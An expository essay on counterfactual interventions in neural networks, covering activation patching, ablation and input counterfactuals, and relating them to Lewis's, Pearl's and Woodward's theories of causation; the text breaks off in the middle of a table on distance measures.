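# Counterfactual interventions on neural networks: from changing inputs to changing internal components

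## Neural networks, their components and what it means to change one

In a counterfactual intervention on a neural network, a researcher changes one thing in the network's computation, lets the rest run as usual, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. The researcher may change the input, such as one word of a sentence, or a number the network computes between input and output. The term "counterfactual" comes from philosophy and refers to what would have happened if something had been different. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey this research in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They report that much early work altered inputs to find where a model's decision flips, while current work mostly alters internal parts to find which of them produce a given behaviour.

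These experiments are necessary because nobody writes a network's internal procedure by hand. People design the training procedure, which specifies how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

### The forward pass

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). Training sets the weights, and in the experiments described here they stay fixed afterwards. One complete trip from input to output is a forward pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, writes out a small case:

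H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

X is the input, Y is the output, and H1 and H2 are the values of the two "hidden" layers in between. The activation of a part of the network is its value on a given input. A neuron, or unit, is a single number within a layer. A component is any part whose output a researcher can read and replace, from one neuron up to a whole layer.

Intervening on a component means setting it to a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it. In the equations above, intervening on the second hidden layer means replacing H2 = f2(H1) with H2 = c, where c is a constant. X and H1 stay the same, and Y becomes f3(c). McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) say in *The Hydra Effect* that a network's compute graph is its causal graph, so the diagram of which number feeds into which also shows where a change can spread.

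*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the example of a tiny network whose answer is "true" when its output is above zero. On the input [0, 1], its two hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". If a researcher sets the first hidden value to 1.34 without changing the input, the output becomes 0.48 and the answer changes to "true".

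### Transformers and the residual stream

Most of the component-level studies concern transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text.

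Each layer contains two blocks that update the vector at each position. The first, the attention block, moves information from one word to another through several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then brings over a weighted mixture of their information. The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. As a useful first approximation, Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

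Neither block overwrites the stream. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on how transformers work inside, describes each block as "reading" from the stream through a linear projection and "writing" to it by addition. After layer L, then, the stream is a sum:

stream after layer L = token's initial vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

This matters a good deal for experiments. A component's contribution is a separate term in the sum, so a researcher can remove it or swap it for another without disturbing what earlier components wrote. Later components take the altered stream as their input, though, so their own outputs may change in turn. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues also omit, on the ground that for a fixed input it does little more than reweight the terms.)

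At the end, unembedding converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Many studies measure behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus that of a competing answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Their test sentences resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time.

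Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a logit difference of 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the right name's probability averaged only 49%, presumably because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those other words. If an intervention halves the probability of both names, the logit difference does not change, which makes it suitable for studying how the model chooses between the two. It also fits the additive structure of the stream. When the final normalisation factor is held at its value from the original run, as McGrath and colleagues do, each logit is a linear function of the stream, and the logit difference splits into one direct contribution per component.

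### Observing and intervening

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a chatbot comes to refuse certain requests. They might record activations while the model handles many prompts and look for activations that predict refusal, often with a probing classifier, a small separate model trained for the purpose. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) work through this case in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. An earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the recorded activations and the refusal, so the two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

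Changing the input avoids this difficulty, because the researcher controls what varies. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and concern a landmark's location, so if the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris, the landmark's name is responsible. But the new word alters activations throughout the network, and the researcher can't tell from the changed answer which of those alterations mattered.

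To find out what a model uses, a researcher has to change an activation while keeping the input the same. Lincroft and colleagues give the model the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". They then run the same prompt again, but replace one vector at layer 20 with the vector the model had computed at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The completion becomes "Paris", although the text still names the Colosseum. Replacing an activation with one from another run is called activation patching. According to Lincroft and colleagues, observational techniques, such as recording activations, show what a model represents, while interventional techniques show what it uses.

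Interventions also have limits. In the refusal case, Joshi and colleagues hold that researchers can conclude that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a single measured effect may be compatible with several accounts of what the component does.

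### A network with three hidden units

The difference between observing and intervening is easiest to see in a network where every number is known. Let the input x be 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural ("the boys") and 0 when it is singular ("the boy"). Three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, each simply copy x. The output y is a score in favour of a plural verb:

y = 3·h1 + 1·h2 + 0·h3

| Run | x | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
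| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural subject, nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Input switched to singular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only h1 set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only h2 set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only h3 set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Someone who only records activations sees only the first two rows. In those rows the three units are indistinguishable. The value of x can be inferred exactly from each unit, and each correlates perfectly with y. The records would be the same for any three weights that add up to 4, such as 0, 0 and 4 instead of 3, 1 and 0. The unit h3 goes up and down with the output only because x drives both.

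Switching the input lowers y from 4 to 0, which shows how much the subject's number affects the output. But all three units change together, so we can't tell how much of the four-point drop each one causes.

The last three rows show how the units differ. Setting h1 to 0 while x stays at 1 gives y = 3·0 + 1·1 + 0·1 = 1, a fall of 3 from the original 4. Setting h2 to 0 instead lowers y by 1, and setting h3 to 0 leaves it unchanged. So all three units carry the information, but only two of them affect the output. The falls add up to 4 because y is a weighted sum, and they may not add up to the original output in a network with nonlinear functions. No input could have produced these rows, since x = 1 forces all three units to 1. This makes the rows informative, but it also calls for some caution, because an unnatural combination of activations may have odd effects in a large network.

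Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ran much the same experiment on a real network. The network was an LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward, with two hidden layers of 650 units. Its task was to give the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where another noun stands between subject and verb. They set each unit's activation to zero, one unit at a time. This is a form of ablation, replacing an activation with a value meant to remove its information.

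Two of the 1,300 units stood out for how much accuracy fell without them. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb fell from 92% to 48%, roughly what guessing would give. Without unit 988, accuracy on the reverse pattern fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Yet a linear model that Lakretz and colleagues trained on the activity of all the other units could still recover whether the subject was singular or plural for several words after the subject.

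Unlike h3, those other units can be useful. Their activity followed the most recent noun, which works in "the boy greets the guy" but is misleading in the hard sentences. Zeroing any single unit did no harm on easy sentences like that one, and Lakretz and colleagues conclude that many units contribute. We know h3 is idle because we can see that its weight is zero. But in a trained network, a unit that makes no difference when ablated alone on one kind of sentence may still matter on another kind or as part of a group.

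### Why networks suit such experiments

Neuroscientists also silence cells and observe the effects, but under much harder conditions. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by someone who studies artificial networks, lists what is easier on the artificial side. A researcher can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs without recording noise, inspect all the connections and their strengths, and set any neuron to any value. Other people can also study the same neuron. Unit 4c:447 of the image classifier InceptionV1 is a car detector in every copy, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to a particular cell because the probe has to come out or the animal dies. The review *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) calls artificial networks "fully observable" and "fully malleable" for similar reasons.

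A brain also changes in response to the experiment. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, while permanently destroying that region caused only a temporary deficit. A trained network with fixed weights does not recover or adapt between runs. An ablation lasts for one run, and the next run starts from the original network.

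Runs are also exactly repeatable. A fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine every activation and the output, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes, so a difference between two runs is not due to chance. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, but most of that variation arises after the forward pass, when the software picks a token at random according to the probabilities. A researcher who measures logits stops before that step. As Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, a forward pass gives identical results when repeated under identical conditions, but a shared server processes requests in batches of varying size. The batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A careful experimenter therefore keeps the batch size, hardware and software the same across the runs being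 compared.

When h1 changes from 1 to 0 and nothing else upstream changes, y falls from 4 to 1. Calling h1 a cause of the output, as most people would and the interpretability literature usually does, requires an account of what causes are. The experiment only compares the outputs of two runs, and one of those runs puts the network in a state it would never have entered by itself. Mueller and colleagues, like many others, rely on the philosopher David Lewis's account, which defines causation by what would have happened otherwise. The next question is whether an edit to an activation fits that definition.

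## Lewis's theory of causation and how an activation change fits it

In 1748, David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where objects similar to the first are always followed by objects similar to the second. He then added, as if it were the same thing, that without the cause the effect would never have existed. Most later philosophers developed the first definition, which is based on regular succession. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, developed the second into a theory.

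### Why regular succession is not enough

A typical regularity theory counts an event as a cause if it belongs to a minimal set of actual conditions that together guarantee the effect, given the laws of nature. A set is minimal if the remaining conditions would no longer guarantee the effect once any member was removed. A struck match, oxygen and dry tinder might form such a set for a fire. Lewis objected that such a set can also include things that are not causes.

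In the standard example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and then brings a storm. If the barometer is working, its fall guarantees that the pressure is low, so a regularity theory may count the fall as a cause of the low pressure, when it is really an effect. The fall also guarantees the storm, so the theory may count it as a cause of the storm too, when it is really an epiphenomenon, a side effect of the real cause that doesn't help produce the storm. A regularity theory has similar trouble with a preempted cause, a backup that would have produced the effect if something else had not done so. Lewis admitted that he couldn't prove such theories beyond repair, but he doubted they could be repaired.

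It's easy to make the barometer mistake with a neural network. In the three-unit example, h3 copies the input x but has a weight of zero, so it can't affect the output y. Yet by the network's equations, x is 1 and y is 4 whenever h3 is 1. If we treat those equations as laws, a regularity theory counts h3 = 1 as a cause of y = 4. Someone who only records activations can observe only regularities of this sort.

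### Causal dependence and causal chains

Lewis wrote that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference", meaning a difference from what would have happened without it. Philosophers had rarely built on this thought because they had no good account of statements about what would have happened. Lewis supplied one using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. He called a world closer the more it resembles the actual world.

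On Lewis's account, "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (It also holds trivially when A is impossible.) For example, "If Ann had switched on the kettle, the water would have boiled" is true. In some worlds, Ann switches on the kettle and the power fails at that moment. But the power did not actually fail, so those worlds differ more from ours than worlds where she switches it on and the water boils.

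Lewis deliberately left the standard of closeness vague. He required only that any two worlds can be compared by how close they are to the actual world, with ties allowed, and that no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself.

He then defined causal dependence between two distinct events, c and e. Event e depends causally on c if both of these counterfactuals are true:

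- If c had occurred, e would have occurred.
- If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred.

When c and e have both happened, the counterfactual "if c had occurred, e would have occurred" is automatically true, because the closest world in which c occurs is the actual one, and e occurs there. The only remaining question is what would have happened without c. An activation experiment has the same structure. The clean run already shows that the output was 4 when h1 was 1, so the researcher needs another run only to learn what the output would have been if h1 had not been 1.

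For Lewis, causation is broader than causal dependence. One event causes another if a chain of causal dependences leads from the first to the second. If e depends causally on d, and d depends causally on c, then c is a cause of e, even if e doesn't depend directly on c. Lewis used such chains to deal with preemption, where another event would have brought about e if c had not occurred.

Lewis's 1973 paper already includes the causal chain, but some interpretability papers date this addition later. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) credits it to a 1986 work. The confusion may come from *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004; first published in 2000), which cites a 1986 publication for the idea.

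Lewis also limited his theory to particular events in a deterministic world, so it doesn't analyse generalisations such as "smoking causes cancer". It doesn't pick out *the* cause of an event either, since every event has many causes and we single one out for our own reasons. The theory therefore applies to the claim "this head's activation was a cause of the model's answer to this prompt", but not to "this head is the mechanism for choosing names", which generalises over prompts and singles out one cause among many.

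### Holding the past fixed

Someone might still argue that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would have been high and there would have been no storm, so the storm depends on the barometer's fall after all. This argument backtracks, meaning that it infers from a change at one time that earlier events must have been different too.

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) gives the example of Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse, because he is still angry. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis accepted that we sometimes reason in this second way. Ordinarily, though, we suppose that the quarrel still happened and that Jim somehow overcame his pride, and Lewis held that causal claims need this ordinary, non-backtracking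 reading. On that reading, if a barometer had not fallen before a storm, its reading would have been wrong and the storm would still have come.

The two readings give different numbers in the three-unit network. The actual input is a plural subject, so x = 1 and y = 4.

| Supposition | y with backtracking | y without backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1 had been 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 had been 0 | 0 | 3 |
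| h3 had been 0 | 0 | 4 |

With backtracking, we reason that h1 could have been 0 only if x had been 0, and then every unit would have been 0. The same reasoning applies to h2 and h3, so all three units appear equally important. Without backtracking, x stays at 1 and only the unit we are asking about changes, so the idle unit no longer looks like a cause.

In a deterministic world, however, the past and the laws of nature together fix the present. For the present to differ while the past stays the same, something must break a law. Lewis accepted this and called the break a small miracle.

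Lewis's main example supposes that President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, and that the button was connected to a fully working missile system. Presumably there would have been a nuclear holocaust. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that Lewis's theory implies otherwise, because a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war.

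Lewis answered by comparing several worlds. In one, history matches ours until just before Nixon presses the button, when a few extra neurons fire in his brain. Everything then follows the laws of nature, and a nuclear holocaust results. Another world contains no miracle, but it must differ from ours throughout the past. In a third, a second tiny miracle stops the signal. That world still doesn't match ours, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and his memories have changed. Erasing every trace would take many miracles of different kinds.

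The counterfactual is true only if the world with the holocaust is the closest one, and Lewis worked out the standard of closeness this requires. Avoiding large and varied violations of law matters most. Next comes having as much of history as possible match the actual world perfectly, and then avoiding even small violations of law. Approximate resemblance to the actual world, such as the mere absence of a holocaust, counts for little or nothing.

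### A patch as a small miracle

Lewis also described a simpler method for ordinary cases, which is to keep the past as it was, make the supposed change, and let the laws determine what happens afterward. He thought this method too rigid for a general theory because it can't handle time travel or a supposition such as "if kangaroos had no tails", which concerns no particular time. But a forward pass has a fixed order and an activation change occurs at a definite point in it, so almost every step of the method applies.

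| Condition in Lewis's recipe | What happens in a patched run |
| --- | --- |
| The supposition is true | The component has the value the researcher chose |
| Everything earlier matches the actual world, up to a short transition | The input and all upstream activations are the same as in the clean run |
| Everything later obeys the actual laws | Downstream components recompute with their usual weights |
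| At the time of the change, nothing differs more than it must | Components alongside the patched one keep their clean values |

Overwriting the activation is the small miracle in Lewis's sense. It breaks the equation that normally sets one component's value, while every other equation in the network still holds.

The short transition is the one part of Lewis's account with no counterpart in activation patching. Lewis included it because of cases like a match lying a foot from the striking surface. If someone had struck the match at noon, it would have started moving shortly before noon, so the very recent past would have been slightly different. A patched activation changes value instantly, and the network can still run because its equations don't require a smooth path from one value to another. But a transition also gives the supposed event a believable history, which a patched value may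 lack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a patched value may be incompatible with its new context and may put the network in a state outside its normal range.

The recipe also allows only one break, which Lewis calls a miracle. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) distinguish ordinary patching from clamping, in which the researcher changes one component and also holds a downstream component at its clean value. Clamping needs a second miracle. A researcher who clamps is therefore asking a different question, namely what would have happened if the first component had changed but the downstream one had somehow not responded.

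Breaking one equation at a time limits what a researcher can find out. Suppose one head's output, a, feeds another head's output, b, and that b lands at ma + c whenever a changes. Let a₀ be the clean value of a. Kadu and colleagues consider a possible extra term in the formula for the model's output:

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

If the researcher patches only b, then a stays at a₀ and the first bracket is zero. If they patch only a, then b recomputes to ma + c and the second bracket is zero. So mechanisms with and without this term give the same result whenever only one head is patched, and differ only when both heads change independently. A finding that a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference therefore holds for the circumstances of that run, but might not hold if an upstream head had been different.

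It may hold well enough in practice. Kadu and colleagues changed an upstream head in GPT-2 small's name-choice circuit while holding fixed the output of a head it feeds into. In the median run, the downstream head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size.

### Distinct events and their absence

Lewis's definition applies only to distinct events. He says that a cause and its effect must not be identical or overlap, and that neither may imply the other. For example, speaking a sentence doesn't cause speaking it loudly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a similar example, in which you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" didn't cause you to write "Larry".

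The activations of a neuron in layer 3 and another in layer 7 are clearly distinct. But a neuron's activation is part of its layer's activation, so those two aren't distinct, and the layer's dependence on the neuron isn't causal.

The residual stream is a harder case. The stream after a given layer is a sum, and each head's output is one of its terms. It seems defensible to call a head's output either a cause of the stream's value or just a part of it. Mathematically, the relation looks like that of a part to a whole, but the hardware stores the head's output, performs an addition and stores the result, and these are separate physical events. The problem disappears if the claimed effect is further downstream, such as a logit that later layers helped to compute.

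It is also unclear what the absence of an activation would be, because a component always has some value, whereas a match can fail to light. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.94 and we ask what would have happened if it had not been 0.94. The closest alternative would seem to be a value like 0.9400001, which would leave the output almost unchanged, so by that standard hardly any activation would cause anything.

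Lewis noticed the same problem with ordinary events. The smallest change to history that removes an event would put a nearly identical one in its place, with nearly the same effects. But when we suppose that an event had not occurred, we normally imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history". Ablation follows this idea, although the researcher still has to decide which value counts as a clean removal.

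Lewis preferred another solution, which became his theory of influence. He considered a range of alterations to the cause rather than a single alternative, including events that happen slightly earlier or in a different manner, and asked whether the effect would have altered correspondingly. One event influences another if whether, when and how the first occurs makes a difference to whether, when and how the second does. One event causes another if a chain of such influences connects them.

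This version suits activations better than the original does. "When" matters little within a forward pass, because the layers always run in the same order, but "how" covers the whole range of values a component could take. Kadu and colleagues set a component's output to various points between its clean value and its value on another prompt. Influence also comes in degrees. In the three-unit network, y changes by three times any change in h1, by the same amount as any change in h2, and not at all when h3 changes.

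Lewis compared influence to exploring a complicated machine by wiggling one part after another to see what else wiggles. He added that we can't really do this with events, since each happens only once, so we would need an oracle to tell us which counterfactuals are true. With a neural network, a researcher can test a counterfactual by running the same input again with the activation changed.

But influence is easy to find. Lewis pointed out that even a distant planet has a minute gravitational effect on a thrown rock, and so slightly affects how it breaks a bottle. We can usually ignore such differences, especially when another cause makes a much bigger one. Similarly, in a transformer, nearly every component is likely to shift the logits slightly. Researchers therefore have to report effect sizes and choose a threshold, which the theory doesn't supply.

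### When closeness has nothing left to do

In Lewis's theory, the closeness of possible worlds determines what else would be different if a supposition were true. In a patching experiment, the researcher has already chosen the input, the component and its new value. The software keeps the upstream activations as they were, and the network's equations determine everything downstream, so there is only one possible outcome and no need to rank worlds. Closeness is needed only if the supposition is less definite, as in "if this head had not picked out Mary", which many different values would satisfy.

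Lewis's official ranking can give the wrong answer for a small network. In the three-unit example, the patched run sets h1 to 0, so one equation fails and y falls to 1. In another possible world, the equation for y fails too, and y stays at 4. That world has two small violations instead of one, but it matches the clean run at one more place, and Lewis ranked perfect match above avoiding small violations. It would therefore count as closer to the clean run, and we would have to say that changing h1 makes no difference to y.

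Nixon's world avoids this because his act leaves so many traces that no small miracle could remove them all. Lewis recognised that this doesn't hold in very simple worlds, such as one with a single atom. A transformer is far from simple, but one further edit can still erase the effect of a patch if it restores the residual stream before any later component uses it. Activations are also physical events on a chip, which leave heat and other traces, but researchers don't rely on those traces. They stipulate that the downstream equations hold, as in the simple recipe.

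### Pearl's equations and Woodward's interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causation makes the same stipulation. It represents a system by structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. Exogenous variables, which may include random noise, come from outside the system, and the equations determine the rest. Pearl writes do(h1 = 0) for the intervention that replaces the equation h1 = x with h1 = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged.

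This do-operator distinguishes intervening from observing. In the three-unit network, every run in which we *observe* h3 = 0 has an output of 0, because h3 is 0 only when x is 0. If x is 1 and we *set* h3 to 0, the output remains 4. These outputs match the answers with and without backtracking, respectively.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gave a related account of what causal claims mean. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must override the usual causes of X, and it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Overwriting an activation meets both conditions when X is the whole activation. If X is one piece of information the activation carries, the second condition is harder to meet, because overwriting it may change other information too.

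Lewis wanted to explain causation without presupposing it, whereas Woodward explains it in terms of intervention, itself a causal concept. This difference matters to philosophers, but much less to someone who can edit an activation and observe the result.

The approaches are also more similar formally than they look. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Galles and Pearl in which two worlds are closer when it takes fewer local interventions to turn one into the other. A world with one patched component is then closer to the actual world than a world with two, which removes the problem with y above.

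Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that a standard interventionist definition of an actual cause has an equivalent in terms of Lewis-style counterfactuals, with no mention of interventions. Their version of a small miracle is a minimal change to a set of causal rules. In one of their examples, pressing a certain key makes a video game character jump, but nobody is pressing it. If someone did, the character *might* jump, but we can't say that it would, because a world where the rule fails counts as no further away than a world where the character jumps. If we add that the rule stays in force, we can say that the character would jump. A patching experiment likewise keeps every equation in force except the one it overrides.

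So does interpretability rest on Lewis or on Pearl and Woodward? Its papers cite both sides. Mueller writes that the field takes Lewis's counterfactual theory for granted, but uses Pearl's framework to define the effects that researchers measure. Lincroft and colleagues present activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis, which Mueller traces to Pearl. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes patching as an instance of Pearl's do-calculus. (Strictly, the do-calculus is a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from other data. A researcher who can carry out the intervention needs only the do-operator.)

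Experimenters take their methods from Pearl, replacing an equation and recomputing without comparing possible worlds. They take from Lewis the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would have been different. But they usually use only his definition of causal dependence and leave out the chains of dependence he used to define causation.

### Whether a patch is a counterfactual

Pearl's framework also leads to an objection to the word "counterfactual". Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if we change something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). For example, a drug trial can show that a treatment helps 60% of patients, but not whether a particular patient who recovered would have recovered without it.

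Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the intervention rung. Mueller uses "counterfactual" for any activation that a component would not naturally have for the given input, including one that a researcher has set to zero. They differ partly in vocabulary, but Joshi and colleagues also think evidence from patching is too weak to support counterfactual claims.

They explain what such a claim would need with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have written if its layer 5 activation had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's method for answering has three steps:

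1. Abduction: use the observed run to infer the outside factors that shaped it.
2. Action: set the layer 5 activation to its Colosseum value.
3. Prediction: compute the new output while keeping the inferred outside factors the same.

According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary patching performs the action step but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require. They suspect that researchers often overlook this. In a pilot study, they had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. But the classification scheme assumed that patching belongs on the intervention rung, so the study doesn't test whether it does.

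A good reply follows from how they define a forward pass, which is deterministic. The only outside factor is the prompt, which the researcher knows exactly, so abduction is trivial. The network's code serves as the structural model. When the researcher patches an activation and reruns the same prompt with the same weights, everything else is kept the same, so the patched run shows what the model would have output in this very case. A researcher can therefore repeat a forward pass from the same starting point, which a doctor can't do with a patient's treatment.

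One of the open questions Joshi and colleagues list is when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers. The two seem to always coincide for a single prompt and an output such as a logit.

Their warning still applies to many published claims. Researchers often report an average over prompts, which doesn't show what would have happened on each one. If a patch raises the logit difference on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest, the average effect is zero even though the patch changed the logit difference on every prompt. The reply also covers only claims about activations. The network's code contains an equation for the layer 5 vector but none for "the model's belief about the city", so a counterfactual about the belief needs a further argument connecting the belief to the vector. Researchers also have to specify what stays fixed, since patching one component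 while clamping another downstream can give a different result from patching alone.

### Where sampling separates the rungs

The reply depends on measuring the output before the software picks a token at random. When a model writes a longer text, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. If a patched model writes a different sentence, the patch or different random draws may be responsible.

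Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, deal with this by writing the randomness as a separate variable. They use a standard procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token w in the vocabulary, draw a random number U(w) from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Then choose the token with the highest total:

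next token = the w with the largest logit(w) + U(w)

This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability that softmax gives it. Once we fix the random numbers, the text is deterministic, so we can change the model, keep the same random numbers, and see what text it would have generated.

An example shows why the noise matters. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2, and a patch changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. On the intervention rung, we ask how often the patched model writes "Paris", which is 60% of the time. But if the unpatched model has just written "Rome", we can also ask whether it would have written "Paris" had we patched it.

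With only these two tokens, any Gumbel noise that makes the patched model write "Rome" would also have made the unpatched model write it. The unpatched model writes "Rome" for 80% of possible draws, and half of those would still produce "Rome" after the patch. So if the unpatched model wrote "Rome", the chance that it would have written "Paris" with the patch is 50%. A different sampler could use a separate, independent random draw whenever the activation is different. Knowing that the model wrote "Rome" is then no help in predicting the other draw, and the chance is 60%. Both samplers give the same probabilities before and after the patch, so measuring those probabilities cannot distinguish them. As Ravfogel and colleagues note, two systems can behave the same under every intervention and still differ in their counterfactuals.

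Ravfogel and colleagues don't know which random numbers a model used to write an existing text, so they sample ones that would have produced it, then run the altered model with those numbers. They tried this on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b and changed the models in several ways, including steering their activations and editing facts in their weights. Even narrow changes had side effects. Interventions aimed at gender, for example, altered unrelated continuations.

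These results assume Gumbel noise. Ravfogel and colleagues defend this choice because it is simple and has long been used in models of human decisions, but they acknowledge that other choices are possible. A researcher who controls the software can take the more direct approach of recording the random seed and rerunning the real sampler. This shows what that sampler would have produced, though the answer may depend on arbitrary details such as the order in which the sampler lists the tokens. Human writing has no recorded seed. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates counterfactual versions of student writing, uses recovered noise to adjust how closely the new text resembles the original.

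According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis later extended causal dependence to chancy events, so that e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. In the example, "Rome" has a chance of 0.8 with the unpatched activation and 0.4 with the patch. A researcher who counts that as much lower can say that "Rome" depended on the activation without knowing whether the model would have written it anyway.

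## Changing the input to find a model's decision boundary

In the older experiments that change a model's input, the researcher often chooses the output first and then looks for the closest input that would produce it. The closeness of possible worlds therefore matters a great deal in these experiments, though it hardly matters in activation patching, where the researcher has already chosen the new value.

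For a model that sorts inputs into classes, an input counterfactual is the smallest change to an input that moves it across the model's decision boundary and so changes the output. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) defines a decision boundary as a partition of the possible inputs into labels. If a bank's model uses only two numbers, we can draw the boundary as a line or curve on a graph, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. We can't graph all possible sentences, but a model that classifies sentences still gives each one a label, and we can check which labels it gives to sentences similar to the one we care about.

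### Searching for the nearest different answer

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such counterfactuals to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can act on this or contest it without knowing how the model works.

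To find a counterfactual, they adapt the procedure that trains a network. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the procedure adjusts the input x′ to make this sum as small as possible:

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The model is f, the original input is x, and y′ is the output we want. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises the distance d from the original input. The procedure keeps raising λ, which increases the penalty for a miss, until the output is close enough to y′. The search can stop at a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. The other solutions it finds can also be useful, because an applicant who can't raise their income may be able to pay off a debt.

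The idea of a closest possible world comes from Lewis, but here closeness only determines which of many true counterfactuals the applicant is told. Wachter and colleagues say their method is more like Pearl's replacement of variables than Lewis's miracles.

### How the distance measure changes the explanation

Suppose a model computes the score 2·x1 + x2 − 4 and approves an application when the score is above zero. An applicant with the input (1, 1) scores 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the model rejects the application. The decision boundary is the line 2·x1 + x2 = 4.

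The score rises fastest in the direction (2, 1), and a step of t·(2, 1) adds 5t to it. The applicant needs one more point, so t = 0.2 and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 1.2). Its distance from (1, 1) is √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.447. (The score there is exactly zero, so the applicant would have to go very slightly further.)

This is the nearest point in a straight line. Other rules give other answers:

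| Rule | Nearest boundary point | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line distance | (1.4, 1.2) | Both inputs |
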